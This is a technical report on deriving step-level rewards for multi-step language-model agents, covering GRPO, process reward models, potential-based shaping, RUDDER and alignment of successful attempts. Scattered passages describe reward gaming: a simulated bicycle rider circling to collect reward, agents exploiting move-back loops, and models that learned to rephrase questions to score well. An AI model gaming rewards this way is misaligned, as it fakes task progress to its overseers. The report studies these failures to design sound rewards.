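# Step-level rewards for multi-step agents without human labels or Monte Carlo rollouts

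## Step-level rewards and why agents lack them

A step-level reward is a score for a single action inside a longer task, such as one click in a web errand or one movement of a robot arm. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from the scores it receives. Language models increasingly work as agents: they read a screen or a text description, choose an action, see what changed and choose again, sometimes for dozens of turns. They usually receive only one score, at the end. Step-level rewards score the earlier turns too, but the two established ways to get them, paying people to label steps and replaying the task many times from each step, are both expensive.

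*ProgRM* (2025), a paper on training agents to operate Android phones, contains a small example of what goes wrong without them. The agents worked in the app of WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, on a set of tasks from *Mobile-Env* (2023) that includes finding articles, rating them, sharing them and bookmarking them. Some trained agents failed because the instruction asked for a thumb-up and they gave a thumb-down. Such an attempt might take five steps: open the search box, type the keywords, pick the right article, scroll to the rating buttons, press the wrong one. Four of the five actions are what a perfect agent would have done. The attempt fails, so it scores 0, and the 0 applies to the search as much as to the thumb-down. (Where a trained model supplied the verdict, matters could be worse, since it sometimes gave the thumb-down ending a high score.)

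### Terms, and what GRPO does with a single score

A *trajectory*, or attempt, is one run at a task, from the first observation to the end. A *step* is one turn of the agent: its output, the action executed and the observation that follows. An *outcome reward* is a score for success or failure, given once, at the end of a trajectory. A *step reward* is a score for a single step, given either before the outcome is known or afterwards, taking the outcome into account. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define an outcome reward as a function that is zero except at the final moment. They attribute the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to the result, to the lack of nonzero rewards before that moment.

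Two older quantities make "a good step" precise. Call the agent's way of choosing actions its policy, π; for a language agent this is the model itself. The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected future reward when π carries on from there. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the agent first takes action $a$. The *advantage* is the difference:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the WikiHow agent succeeds 50% of the time from the results page and 70% of the time once it has the right article open. Opening the article then has an advantage of +0.2. Pressing thumb-down, which reduces the chance of success from 70% to zero, has an advantage of −0.7. The failed attempt contains both steps, and an ideal training signal would reward the first and punish the second.

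Traditional algorithms estimate advantages with a second network, a critic, which learns the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic, partly because it is usually about as large as the model in training, and partly because a reward that lands only on the last token makes it hard to learn accurate values for the earlier ones. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a *group* of several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, with outcome reward $R_i$, gets

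$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt gets that same number. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with a clip on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

In a group of four attempts at the thumb-up task, one succeeds, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

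| Attempt | What the agent does | Outcome reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the article, presses thumb-up | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Finds the article, presses thumb-down | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Never finds the article | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Scrolls down until time runs out | 0 | −0.58 |

Typing the right keywords receives +1.73 in attempt A and −0.58 in attempt B, though it is the same action in the same place. B did nearly everything right, but its reward is no higher than D's. If A took unnecessary steps before finding the article, those steps also receive +1.73.

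GRPO still trains agents despite this. Good keywords turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the errors tend to average out over many groups. Some attempts must succeed for this to work, since a group of failures yields only zeros, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out. Long tasks also need a lot of averaging. In a common household simulation, an attempt can run to 50 steps and over 20,000 tokens, all of which share one number (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*). Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single end score becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by creating step-level signals.

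GRPO can already use that signal. *DeepSeekMath* describes a second version of GRPO in which a PRM scores every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The open question is where an agent's step scores should come from.

### ALFWorld and WebShop

Most of the evidence comes from two simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (2020) is a text version of household tasks from the visual benchmark ALFRED. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reproduces a sample in which the agent is told that it is in a room with an armchair and a coffee table and must put a pillow in the armchair. The agent replies with commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "heat". According to *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*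 (2026), ALFWorld has 4,639 task instances in six categories. Some only require moving an object, while others require cleaning, heating or cooling it first, examining it under a light, or moving two objects.

*WebShop* (2022) imitates an online store. The agent gets an instruction describing a product, searches, clicks through pages and buys something, and software scores how well the purchase matches the instruction. Researchers report this graded score alongside the success rate. Even a very large model can do poorly here without training in the store. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B succeeded on 17.2% of tasks with only a prompt, while the better of two models trained in the store with variants of GRPO that compare steps passed 75%.

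Both environments were still the standard tests in October 2026, when *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) used the usual settings of at most 50 turns in ALFWorld, at most 15 in WebShop, and 16 tasks with eight attempts each per update. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives the usual ALFWorld reward as 10 for success and 0 for failure, with 0.1 subtracted for an invalid action. That deduction is technically a step reward, but it depends only on whether the environment can execute the command. Success rates from different papers often cannot be compared because the settings vary. For example, some papers stop ALFWorld attempts at 30 steps, or WebShop attempts at 6.

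### Labels from people, labels from replays

PRMs were first used with language models in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced the first large set of step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on these labels, choosing among many candidate solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems in a test set and beat a model trained on final answers alone. Human labelling was too expensive for controlled comparisons at full scale, so the team ran them on smaller models, using their largest PRM in place of the labellers to grade the training data.

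Labelling an agent's steps is difficult even with enough money to pay annotators. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, observe that an agent's actions have no such clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back and lose almost nothing. An agent that leaves the page it needs so that it can log in seems to move away from its goal, even though the task requires it. A labeller would have to judge how much closer each action brings the agent to success, which is much harder than checking whether a step is correct.

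That quantity can be measured by brute force. A *Monte Carlo rollout* is a fresh continuation sampled from an intermediate step, and the share of continuations that succeed estimates the step's value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, brought this to mathematical PRMs. For each step of a solution, a "completer" model wrote eight continuations to a final answer. A hard label marks the step good if any continuation reaches the known correct answer; a soft label is the fraction that do. The team checked the idea against 160 steps they had labelled by hand and found 86% accuracy for hard labels with four continuations. More continuations made hard labels worse, since with enough tries a strong model will reach the right answer from a bad step. (The 86% also belongs to a 70-billion-parameter completer, whereas a 7-billion one wrote the actual training labels.)

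The labels helped in training. With step rewards, Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems, compared with 81.8% with an outcome reward model. On the harder MATH set, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. Outcome rewards alone produced most of the gain, and the step labels added about two points. Wang and colleagues name the computing cost of the continuations as a limitation, though they say it is well below the cost of human labelling.

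### What replaying costs an agent

Labelling one 50-step attempt with eight continuations per step requires 50 × 8 = 400 continuations. These are shorter than full attempts; a continuation from step 30, for example, has only 20 steps left. If every continuation runs to the 50-step limit, the total is 8 × (49 + 48 + … + 0) = 9,800 steps, or 196 times the length of the original attempt. Labelling all 128 attempts in a training update of the usual size would take 51,200 continuations.

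The normal practice is to label a sample of steps, train a process reward model (PRM) on it, and reuse the PRM across policy updates. But a step's value depends on the policy, so the labels become outdated as the agent improves and eventually need to be replaced.

Replaying is also easier in mathematics, because a half-finished solution is text that can be pasted back into the model. Replaying an agent's task means restoring the state of a phone, a website or a kitchen. *ProgRM* avoids Monte Carlo labels because phone agents run on heavy simulators, which often cannot roll back or restore a state quickly. Without a saved state, an agent can return to step 30 only by repeating the first 29 actions, and repeating actions in this way raises the total from 9,800 steps to 20,000. The same actions may also lead to a different state, because an agent's environment can respond unpredictably, as Choudhury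 (2025) stresses in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. Outside a simulator, an agent cannot undo an email it has sent or an order it has paid for to collect seven more samples.

Xi and colleagues directly compared the token use of restart-based labelling, with 16 continuations per step, and their own method, which needs no restarts. Per labelled attempt, the restart method used roughly 30 times as many tokens in WebShop and 45 times as many in BabyAI, a grid world with text instructions. Total token use differed by less than the arithmetic above suggests, 1.9 times in WebShop and 2.8 times in BabyAI, because the restart method labelled only one attempt per task while the other method labelled sixteen. The tasks were also short, capped at 6 turns in WebShop and 20 in BabyAI.

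Their alternative trains the PRM, $M$, on complete attempts by temporal-difference learning. The last step's target is the actual outcome. Each earlier step's target comes from the model's own current estimates, by way of the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M(s_t,a_t) - M(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

where γ discounts later rewards. A weighted sum of this surprise and the later ones, with weights that shrink over time, estimates the step's advantage, and adding the previous step's score turns that into a target for the PRM. When the PRM then guided a search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight next actions from each, WebShop success was 76.0%, against 70.5% with restart-based labels; in BabyAI the scores were 89.8 and 88.3. That is decent evidence that restarts are not worth their price, at least on short tasks, although sixteen times as many labelled attempts may explain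 the difference as well as the method does.

This comparison was possible because WebShop is a simulator that can be restarted. Much of the evidence for methods that avoid restarts therefore comes from environments where restarting is feasible. Far fewer experiments use phones and robots, which need these methods most.

### What counts as "without labels or rollouts"

Methods here may use complete trajectories but may not restart from intermediate steps. GRPO already produces eight complete attempts per task, so a method that extracts step rewards from them needs no extra runs. A method that returns to step 30 and samples again needs more.

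The literature's terminology does not follow this distinction. Choudhury says that his PRM learns from "Monte Carlo rollouts", but these are whole attempts from the start of the task, 10,000 per iteration. He groups them by state and action, and the training target for each state-action pair is the average discounted reward of the attempts that passed through it. The method never restarts from an intermediate step, so it falls within the scope of this report. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on held-out ALFWorld tasks from 64.9% to 88.1% in three iterations. One weakness follows from his definitions. Because a state is the entire history so far, two attempts share state-action pairs only until they first diverge, and the targets for many later pairs must be based on a single attempt.

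"Without human labels" can mean that nobody labelled steps for the task at hand (the weak reading) or that no human labels went into the signal at any point upstream (the strong reading). The small models that Lightman and colleagues trained on their large PRM's grades meet only the weak reading, because the large PRM was itself trained on 800,000 human labels. Applying a ready-made PRM such as Web-Shepherd or GUI-Shepherd to a new website also meets only the weak reading, since both mix human and automatic annotation according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). A general chat model used as a judge was probably trained on human ratings too.

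Choudhury's InversePRM is a less clear case. It uses no outcome reward and learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own. It reached 86.6% on ALFWorld after two iterations. The 10,000 demonstrations came from another model, which had learned from GPT-4o's feedback, so any human contribution came through at least two models. Most papers that advertise label-free rewards use the term in the weak sense. Even then, someone has usually written the test that decides whether an attempt succeeded, just as Wang and colleagues needed the correct answer to every problem.

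Besides critics that learn from whole attempts, five sources of step-level signal fit within these limits. Successful attempts at a task tend to share certain steps, so a program can extract the common sequence and reward other attempts for matching parts of it. Attempts at the same task also pass through identical states, so the outcomes of different actions from the same state can be compared without running more attempts. The ratio of two models' probabilities for the same action gives an *implicit reward* without a separate scoring model. A general-purpose model can read the attempt and judge each step against written instructions. For robots, a model can estimate from video how much of the task is done and reward each step by the change in that estimate, a method related to potential-based shaping in reinforcement learning.

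## What a step reward should measure

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a blue waterproof jacket in size M. It succeeds 40% of the time from the search results page. It opens a jacket that fits the description, but size M is sold out. The results page didn't show this, so the click was sensible. But this agent seldom goes back, and it succeeds only 5% of the time from the sold-out page. Whether the click should earn a reward depends on what the reward measures.

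A step reward can measure five main things. *Correctness* marks a step as valid or invalid, regardless of what follows. *Progress* estimates how much of the task the agent has completed; here, opening a matching product, choosing the size, adding it to the basket and paying each count for a quarter. The other three are based on the agent's chance of success: the *value* of the state reached, the *change in value* over the step, and the *advantage* of the action.

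| Step | Valid? | Change in progress | Value before | Value reached | Change in value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the jacket that turns out to be sold out | yes | +0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Goes back from it to the results | yes | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Refreshes the sold-out page and finds size M in stock | yes | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.85 | about 0 |
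| With the right jacket open and in stock, reads the reviews | yes | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

All four steps are valid, so a correctness score rates them equally. Progress rewards the first step, which enters the trap, and penalizes the second, which leaves it. Value gives 0.85 to reading reviews, which wastes a little time, and only 0.30 to the step that rescued the errand, because the agent was already in a good position when it read the reviews. Subtracting the value before each step fixes this, but the resulting change in value still rewards luck. A refresh finds new stock about once in fifty tries and otherwise wastes a turn, leaving a 3% chance of success, so on average it changes almost nothing (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.05). The change in value is still 0.85 for a lucky refresh, while the advantage is about zero. The change in value and the advantage are equal when the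 environment responds predictably and the only reward comes at the end.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the same objection to value, using the case of a search that keeps only the two best partial solutions to a mathematics problem. If the search ranks them by value, it can keep a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discard one that raised it by 0.20 from a less promising start.

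Rewarding correct steps has worked well in mathematics, where one false line often invalidates the rest. In experiments by Lightman and colleagues, step correctness labels outperformed outcome labels at every training set size. But Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. That seems even more true of agents, which often have to search the wrong places before they find the right one.

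### Potential-based shaping

An agent that trains on a badly chosen step reward may learn to collect the reward instead of doing the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that repeats the pair forever earns more than 100.

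Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds to the original reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is again the discount. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa, however poor the potential. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus carries that guarantee.

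The short proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds up the bonuses over an attempt. Each state's potential enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when it leaves, so everything cancels except the two ends. If G is the original return (the discounted sum of rewards) and T the number of steps, the new return is

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

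The bonus cannot change which policy is best if both leftover terms are the same for all policies. The starting term is the same because the agent does not choose where it starts. The final term goes to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. But agents' tasks end, so the designer must set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to Grześ (2017).

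Above all, the potential must not depend on the policy under evaluation. If a designer scores each policy using its own value function as the potential, Φ(s₀) is that policy's expected return. The formula subtracts Φ(s₀), so every policy scores zero on average, however good it is. A value function frozen at an earlier stage of training avoids this problem. The potential may even change over time, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, because the terms still cancel as long as the number added on arriving at a state is the number subtracted on leaving it.

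A step reward must also measure a potential Φ(s), which depends only on the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping with such a potential lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the ranking of actions does not change. Advantages do not change either, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a bonus that varies with the action, such as a Q-value or a log-probability, does not cancel when actions are compared and can change the best policy. (The log-ratio of two suitably related models is an exception, derived in a later section.) In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues devised a way to convert any reward into a potential over states, actions and time, but *Action-Dependent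 Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites later work in which this conversion also changed the optimal policy.

Suppose a household agent picks up a pillow, which raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.5, and then puts it back where it was. With γ = 1, the bonuses are +0.3 and −0.3, so the loop earns no net reward. If the designer drops the negative changes, perhaps to avoid penalizing the agent, each loop earns 0.3. Four loops then earn more than a success worth 1, and a 50-turn ALFWorld attempt allows 25 loops, for a total of 7.5. Leaving γ out of the formula also rewards the loop, but by less. With γ = 0.9, the correct bonuses give the loop a discounted total of −0.038, whereas plain differences give 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = +0.03.

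Giving the bonus for each milestone only once stops bonuses from accumulating, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectory scores higher. Bonuses repeated at every step are worse, since they can favour needlessly long attempts.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that the agent will find it quickly. In Klassen's account, the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because every state then has a value of zero after shaping and the agent need only look at the next reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose Q-values start out at the potential, so a good potential works like a good initial estimate of the Q-values. Ng and colleagues had already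 built a potential from subgoals in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected.

With γ = 1 and terminal potentials at zero, the bonuses in every attempt at a task add up to the same number, −Φ(s₀). If GRPO sums them into one total per attempt, subtracting the group mean removes that constant, and the update is exactly the same as without the bonuses. They matter only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. From step t onwards the bonuses sum to −Φ(s_t), so the same final success counts for less when the step started from a promising state.

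A near miss and a hopeless failure also end with equal totals. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps to the classical form. A language model writes a progress function for each subtask, and the agent receives the success reward plus the change in overall progress. *Tev* (2026) deliberately departs from that form. Its agents keep the progress they made when an attempt fails, so failures rank by how far they got. Only an attempt that passes the task's test reaches a potential of 1, so any pass outscores any failure.

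That ordering of attempts does not carry over to policies. If each attempt starts from zero, a policy that always gets 90% of the way but never finishes earns 0.9 per attempt, while one that succeeds half the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.5. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that anyone who trains on language-model feedback should use the potential form or justify departing from it. *Tev* has a justification, because on tasks the agent cannot yet solve, a group of failures would otherwise provide nothing to learn from.

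### Dividing the outcome among the steps

Shaping keeps the outcome reward at the end and adds step rewards to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead moves the outcome reward to the steps that contributed to it. A network predicts the final return after each step, and the step's reward is the change in that prediction. A final correction adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction. If the predictions for a successful attempt are 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, the step rewards are 0.40, −0.35, +0.25 and +0.50. These sum to 0.80, and the actual return is 1, so the correction is 0.20.

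Each attempt keeps its original total reward, so the optimal policies stay the same even when the predictions are poor. Good predictions speed up learning. In the ideal case, each step's expected reward is the difference between successive Q-values, and the expected reward after that step is zero. The learner can then evaluate an action by averaging its immediate reward, without waiting for the attempt to end.

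Arjona-Medina and colleagues built one task to show the weakness of potential-based shaping. Only the first two of its 20 moves matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. *RUDDER* learned the task exponentially faster than shaping did. Its advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games, where it had the higher final score on 29 and the same training algorithm without it was ahead on 23. The researchers list very long sequences and spurious rewards as limitations, which is a concern for agents whose attempts run to tens of thousands of tokens.

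Later methods divide the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share, much as GRPO does with its advantage, and another that fits step rewards by least squares so that they add up to the return. Align-RUDDER uses the steps that successful attempts share, which the next section covers.

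*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to GRPO. It multiplies each turn's advantage by a positive weight, and the weights average one over the attempt. Because the weights are positive, a process score can't reverse the sign set by the outcome, but this also preserves some of GRPO's original mistake. In the thumb-down attempt described earlier, a weight of 0.5 would change the search's advantage from −0.58 to −0.29, so training would still discourage a correct search.

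### Why advantages work and Q-values can fail

An advantage is itself a shaped reward. For any fixed policy μ, with γ = 1,

$$A^\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + V^\mu(s')\big] - V^\mu(s)$$

which is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus with $V^\mu$ as the potential, averaged over what the environment might do next. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove what follows from this. If the advantages of μ serve as step rewards, a policy π collects J(π) − J(μ) on average, where J is the expected original return. J(μ) is the same whatever π does, so the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return. The result tolerates an imperfect estimate of the advantage, with a loss that grows with the length of the task, provided the estimate is accurate across the states and actions that other policies might visit.

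Q-values have no such property, and Jia and colleagues give a two-step counterexample. The agent first turns left or right, which earns no reward. Its second action then earns 1 or 0 if it turned left, and 2/3 or 1/2 if it turned right. The Q-values come from a policy that turns left and would pick the worse second action on either side.

| Route, with the better second action | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
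|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Summing Q-values ranks the worse route higher because it counts that route's expected reward at the first step and again when the reward arrives. The advantages add up to exactly the true returns. Scores for isolated steps do not show whether a step reward preserves the best behaviour. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), it does so only if the actions that maximise its total also maximise the outcome.

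The advantage of any fixed policy is thus a valid step reward, but Setlur and colleagues argue that some policies' advantages are far more useful than others. They call the policy that supplies the advantages the *prover*. If the prover is the policy in training, its exact advantages add nothing to the average update, since a standard algorithm already works them out from the outcomes. Good estimates of these advantages can still help by reducing noise, as Choudhury's gains on ALFWorld suggest, because GRPO's single number per attempt is noisy. The advantages are close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails from every state or so strong that it succeeds from every state.

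A useful prover separates the steps the agent actually takes, without ranking them too differently from the agent's own advantages. One way to get such a prover is to let the agent try K times and keep the best attempt, which turns a success chance of Q into 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, a gap of 20 percentage points. With K = 4, the chances become 34% and 76%, and the gap roughly doubles to 42 points. With K = 32, they become 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

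Experiments by Setlur and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained *process advantage verifiers*, models that predict a prover's advantages, and used them on mathematics problems with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In search with the smallest model, a prover with K = 4 beat those with K = 2 and K = 32. In reinforcement learning, adding the predicted advantages to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter model. Training on a strong prover's Q-values produced models that just rephrased the question, because a strong prover can still succeed after a useless step. The training labels came from Monte Carlo rollouts, which are often impractical for agents, but the prover's advantage can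 serve as the target however it is estimated.

### How much data step rewards save

Jia and colleagues also asked whether learning from outcomes needs much more data than learning from true step rewards. They start with a fixed set of n attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. A program fits step rewards by least squares, so that the scores in each attempt add up to the recorded total, and passes them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For tasks of H steps, the error in judging a policy is at most of the order of

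$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the judged policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data does. Outcome labels are therefore no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a factor polynomial in H. This is surprising because a fitted model could be wrong by +0.3 at one step and −0.3 at another and still match the total. But if many attempts pass through the same state and the errors before it vary, the errors in the totals vary too, so the model can't match every total.

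The proof assumes that the true step reward is among the candidates, that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the current state contains everything relevant to later steps. It also needs reasonably good coverage of states, which is hard to achieve for a language agent. If the agent's state is the entire history, as in Choudhury's method, covering states means covering whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models that treat each token as an action.

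*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that, for fixed datasets, learning from outcome labels instead of step rewards adds one extra factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that gathers its own data can also learn efficiently from outcomes under suitable conditions. But it also describes a two-step problem in which the number of attempts grows exponentially with the dimension d of the reward function when the agent sees only outcomes, compared with roughly d² when it sees step rewards.

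The exception Ren and Xie give looks more like an agent's task. An attempt succeeds only if all H steps are right, and the data record only whether it succeeded. Any learner may then need on the order of 2^H attempts, or about a million for 20 steps. How close a real task comes to this probably depends on whether mistakes are visible before the task ends. For example, the learner can associate a basket that shows size L with failure. But if the wrong choice stays hidden until the purchase fails, a reliable step reward could save far more data than the polynomial bound suggests.

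## Finding the steps that successful attempts share

The easiest source of step rewards is the attempts an agent has already made. Suppose an agent has succeeded three times at finding a WikiHow article and bookmarking it. It opened the wrong menu first in one attempt, scrolled to the bottom of the article in another, and went back and repeated its search in the third. In all three, it searched, opened the article and pressed the bookmark button. A program can line up the attempts, extract those three shared steps and reward other attempts that include them.

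Methods of this kind assume that the steps shared by successful attempts at a task are probably the ones the task requires. Every success must contain the required steps, but successes can also share steps that the task does not require. Suppose a useless step appears in 30% of successful attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five of them all contain it is about 0.2% (0.3⁵). If the step appears in 95% of successful attempts, the chance rises to 77%, and if it appears in all of them, comparing more successes will never show that it is useless. Attempts by one model share that model's habits, so varying the attempts matters as much as collecting more of them.

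### From doorways to aligned demonstrations

The idea is much older than language agents. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for subgoals, which are states worth reaching on the way to the goal. For example, if an agent starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the next, its successful paths cross different squares but all pass through the doorway. To find such states, the method treats each attempt as a bag of states labelled only as a success or a failure. A state has high diverse density if it lies on or near many successful paths and few failed ones. The agent can then learn a separate skill for getting to the doorway.

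The calculation uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. The square next to the starting point lies on every successful path, but it also lies on every failed one, so it scores low. Several later methods compare only the successful attempts, which discards useful information.

RUDDER uses an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to predict returns, and moves the outcome reward to the steps that contributed to it. An LSTM needs many examples, but successes are scarce on hard tasks. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the stretches that related proteins share. The method has five steps.

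1. **Events.** A program looks at how the state changes from one step to the next and clusters similar changes. Each cluster is one type of event, such as a log entering the inventory, and each demonstration becomes a sequence of events.
2. **Scoring matrix.** Aligning an event with another of the same type earns 1/p, where p is that type's share of all events in the demonstrations. Aligning two different types usually costs a small fixed amount. An event type that makes up 2% of the events earns 50 and one that makes up 25% earns 4, so rare events count for more.
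3. **Multiple sequence alignment.** ClustalW, a standard program from biology, inserts gaps into the sequences so that matching events fall into the same column. It aims for the highest total score over all pairs of sequences.
4. **Profile.** Each column gets a score for every event type, which is high where the demonstrations agree on that event.
5. **Reward.** After each step of a new attempt, the program aligns the attempt so far with the profile. The step's reward is the change in the alignment score.

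If τₜ is the attempt up to step t and S is its alignment score, the reward is

$$R_{t+1} = C\,\big[S(\tau_t) - S(\tau_{t-1})\big]$$

The constant C scales the rewards so that their sum matches the original return on average over the demonstrations. As in RUDDER, a correction at the end of each attempt makes up any difference between the sum of its rewards and its actual return. Suppose an agent must fetch a key and open a chest, and fetching the key raises the scaled score from 0 to 0.4. An agent that takes the key but never opens the chest gets +0.4 at the key and −0.4 at the end, for a total of zero. A poor alignment can therefore slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

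Patil and colleagues tested the alignment on a one-dimensional version of this key-and-chest task, where they knew which events mattered. They counted an important event as detected if its reward was above the average for the attempt. With 2, 5 or 10 training episodes, alignment detected 96% of the important events on average, while the LSTM detected 46%. In two grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight, the method also needed significantly fewer episodes than its competitors to reach 80% of the demonstrations' return when it had ten or fewer demonstrations.

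The hardest test was mining a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires a long chain of gathering materials and making tools. The agent received a reward only for the diamond. The team aligned the ten shortest successful demonstrations by human players, using 19 event types that correspond to changes in the inventory. The trained agent obtained a diamond in only 0.1% of attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 80% on each of the 31 sub-tasks into which the alignment had split the task. An agent with a 50% success rate on each would obtain a diamond about once in two billion attempts.

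The mined rewards only partly explain the result. The team also used the alignment to decide where to cut the demonstrations into pieces. They trained a separate sub-agent to imitate each piece, improved the sub-agents with reinforcement learning, and initialized the main agent by running them in the order of the alignment. The result is good evidence that alignment finds useful subgoals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the agent for each one.

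Alignment also has two requirements that are hard to meet with language agents. The demonstrations must follow the same underlying strategy. If they share no events, the profile contains nothing useful and the agent is again rewarded only at the end of the attempt. The method also works best with about 20 event types, close to the number of amino acids that the biological software expects. With many more types, it becomes hard to tell a good alignment from a chance one. Clustering can reduce the number, but it may merge events that should stay separate. A phone agent can type any search phrase, and two phrases that mean the same thing may not share a word.

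### Recipes for phone tasks

*ProgRM* deals with both problems, using a simpler kind of alignment. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two sequences is the longest list of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The ordinary version requires exact matches. The soft version gives each pair of actions a matching score f between 0 and 1:

| Pair of actions | Score |
|---|---|
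| Different types, such as a click and a scroll | 0 |
| Both type text, or both give an answer | Similarity of the two texts, as measured by a sentence-embedding model |
| Both do nothing | 0.4 |
| Any other pair of the same type | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |

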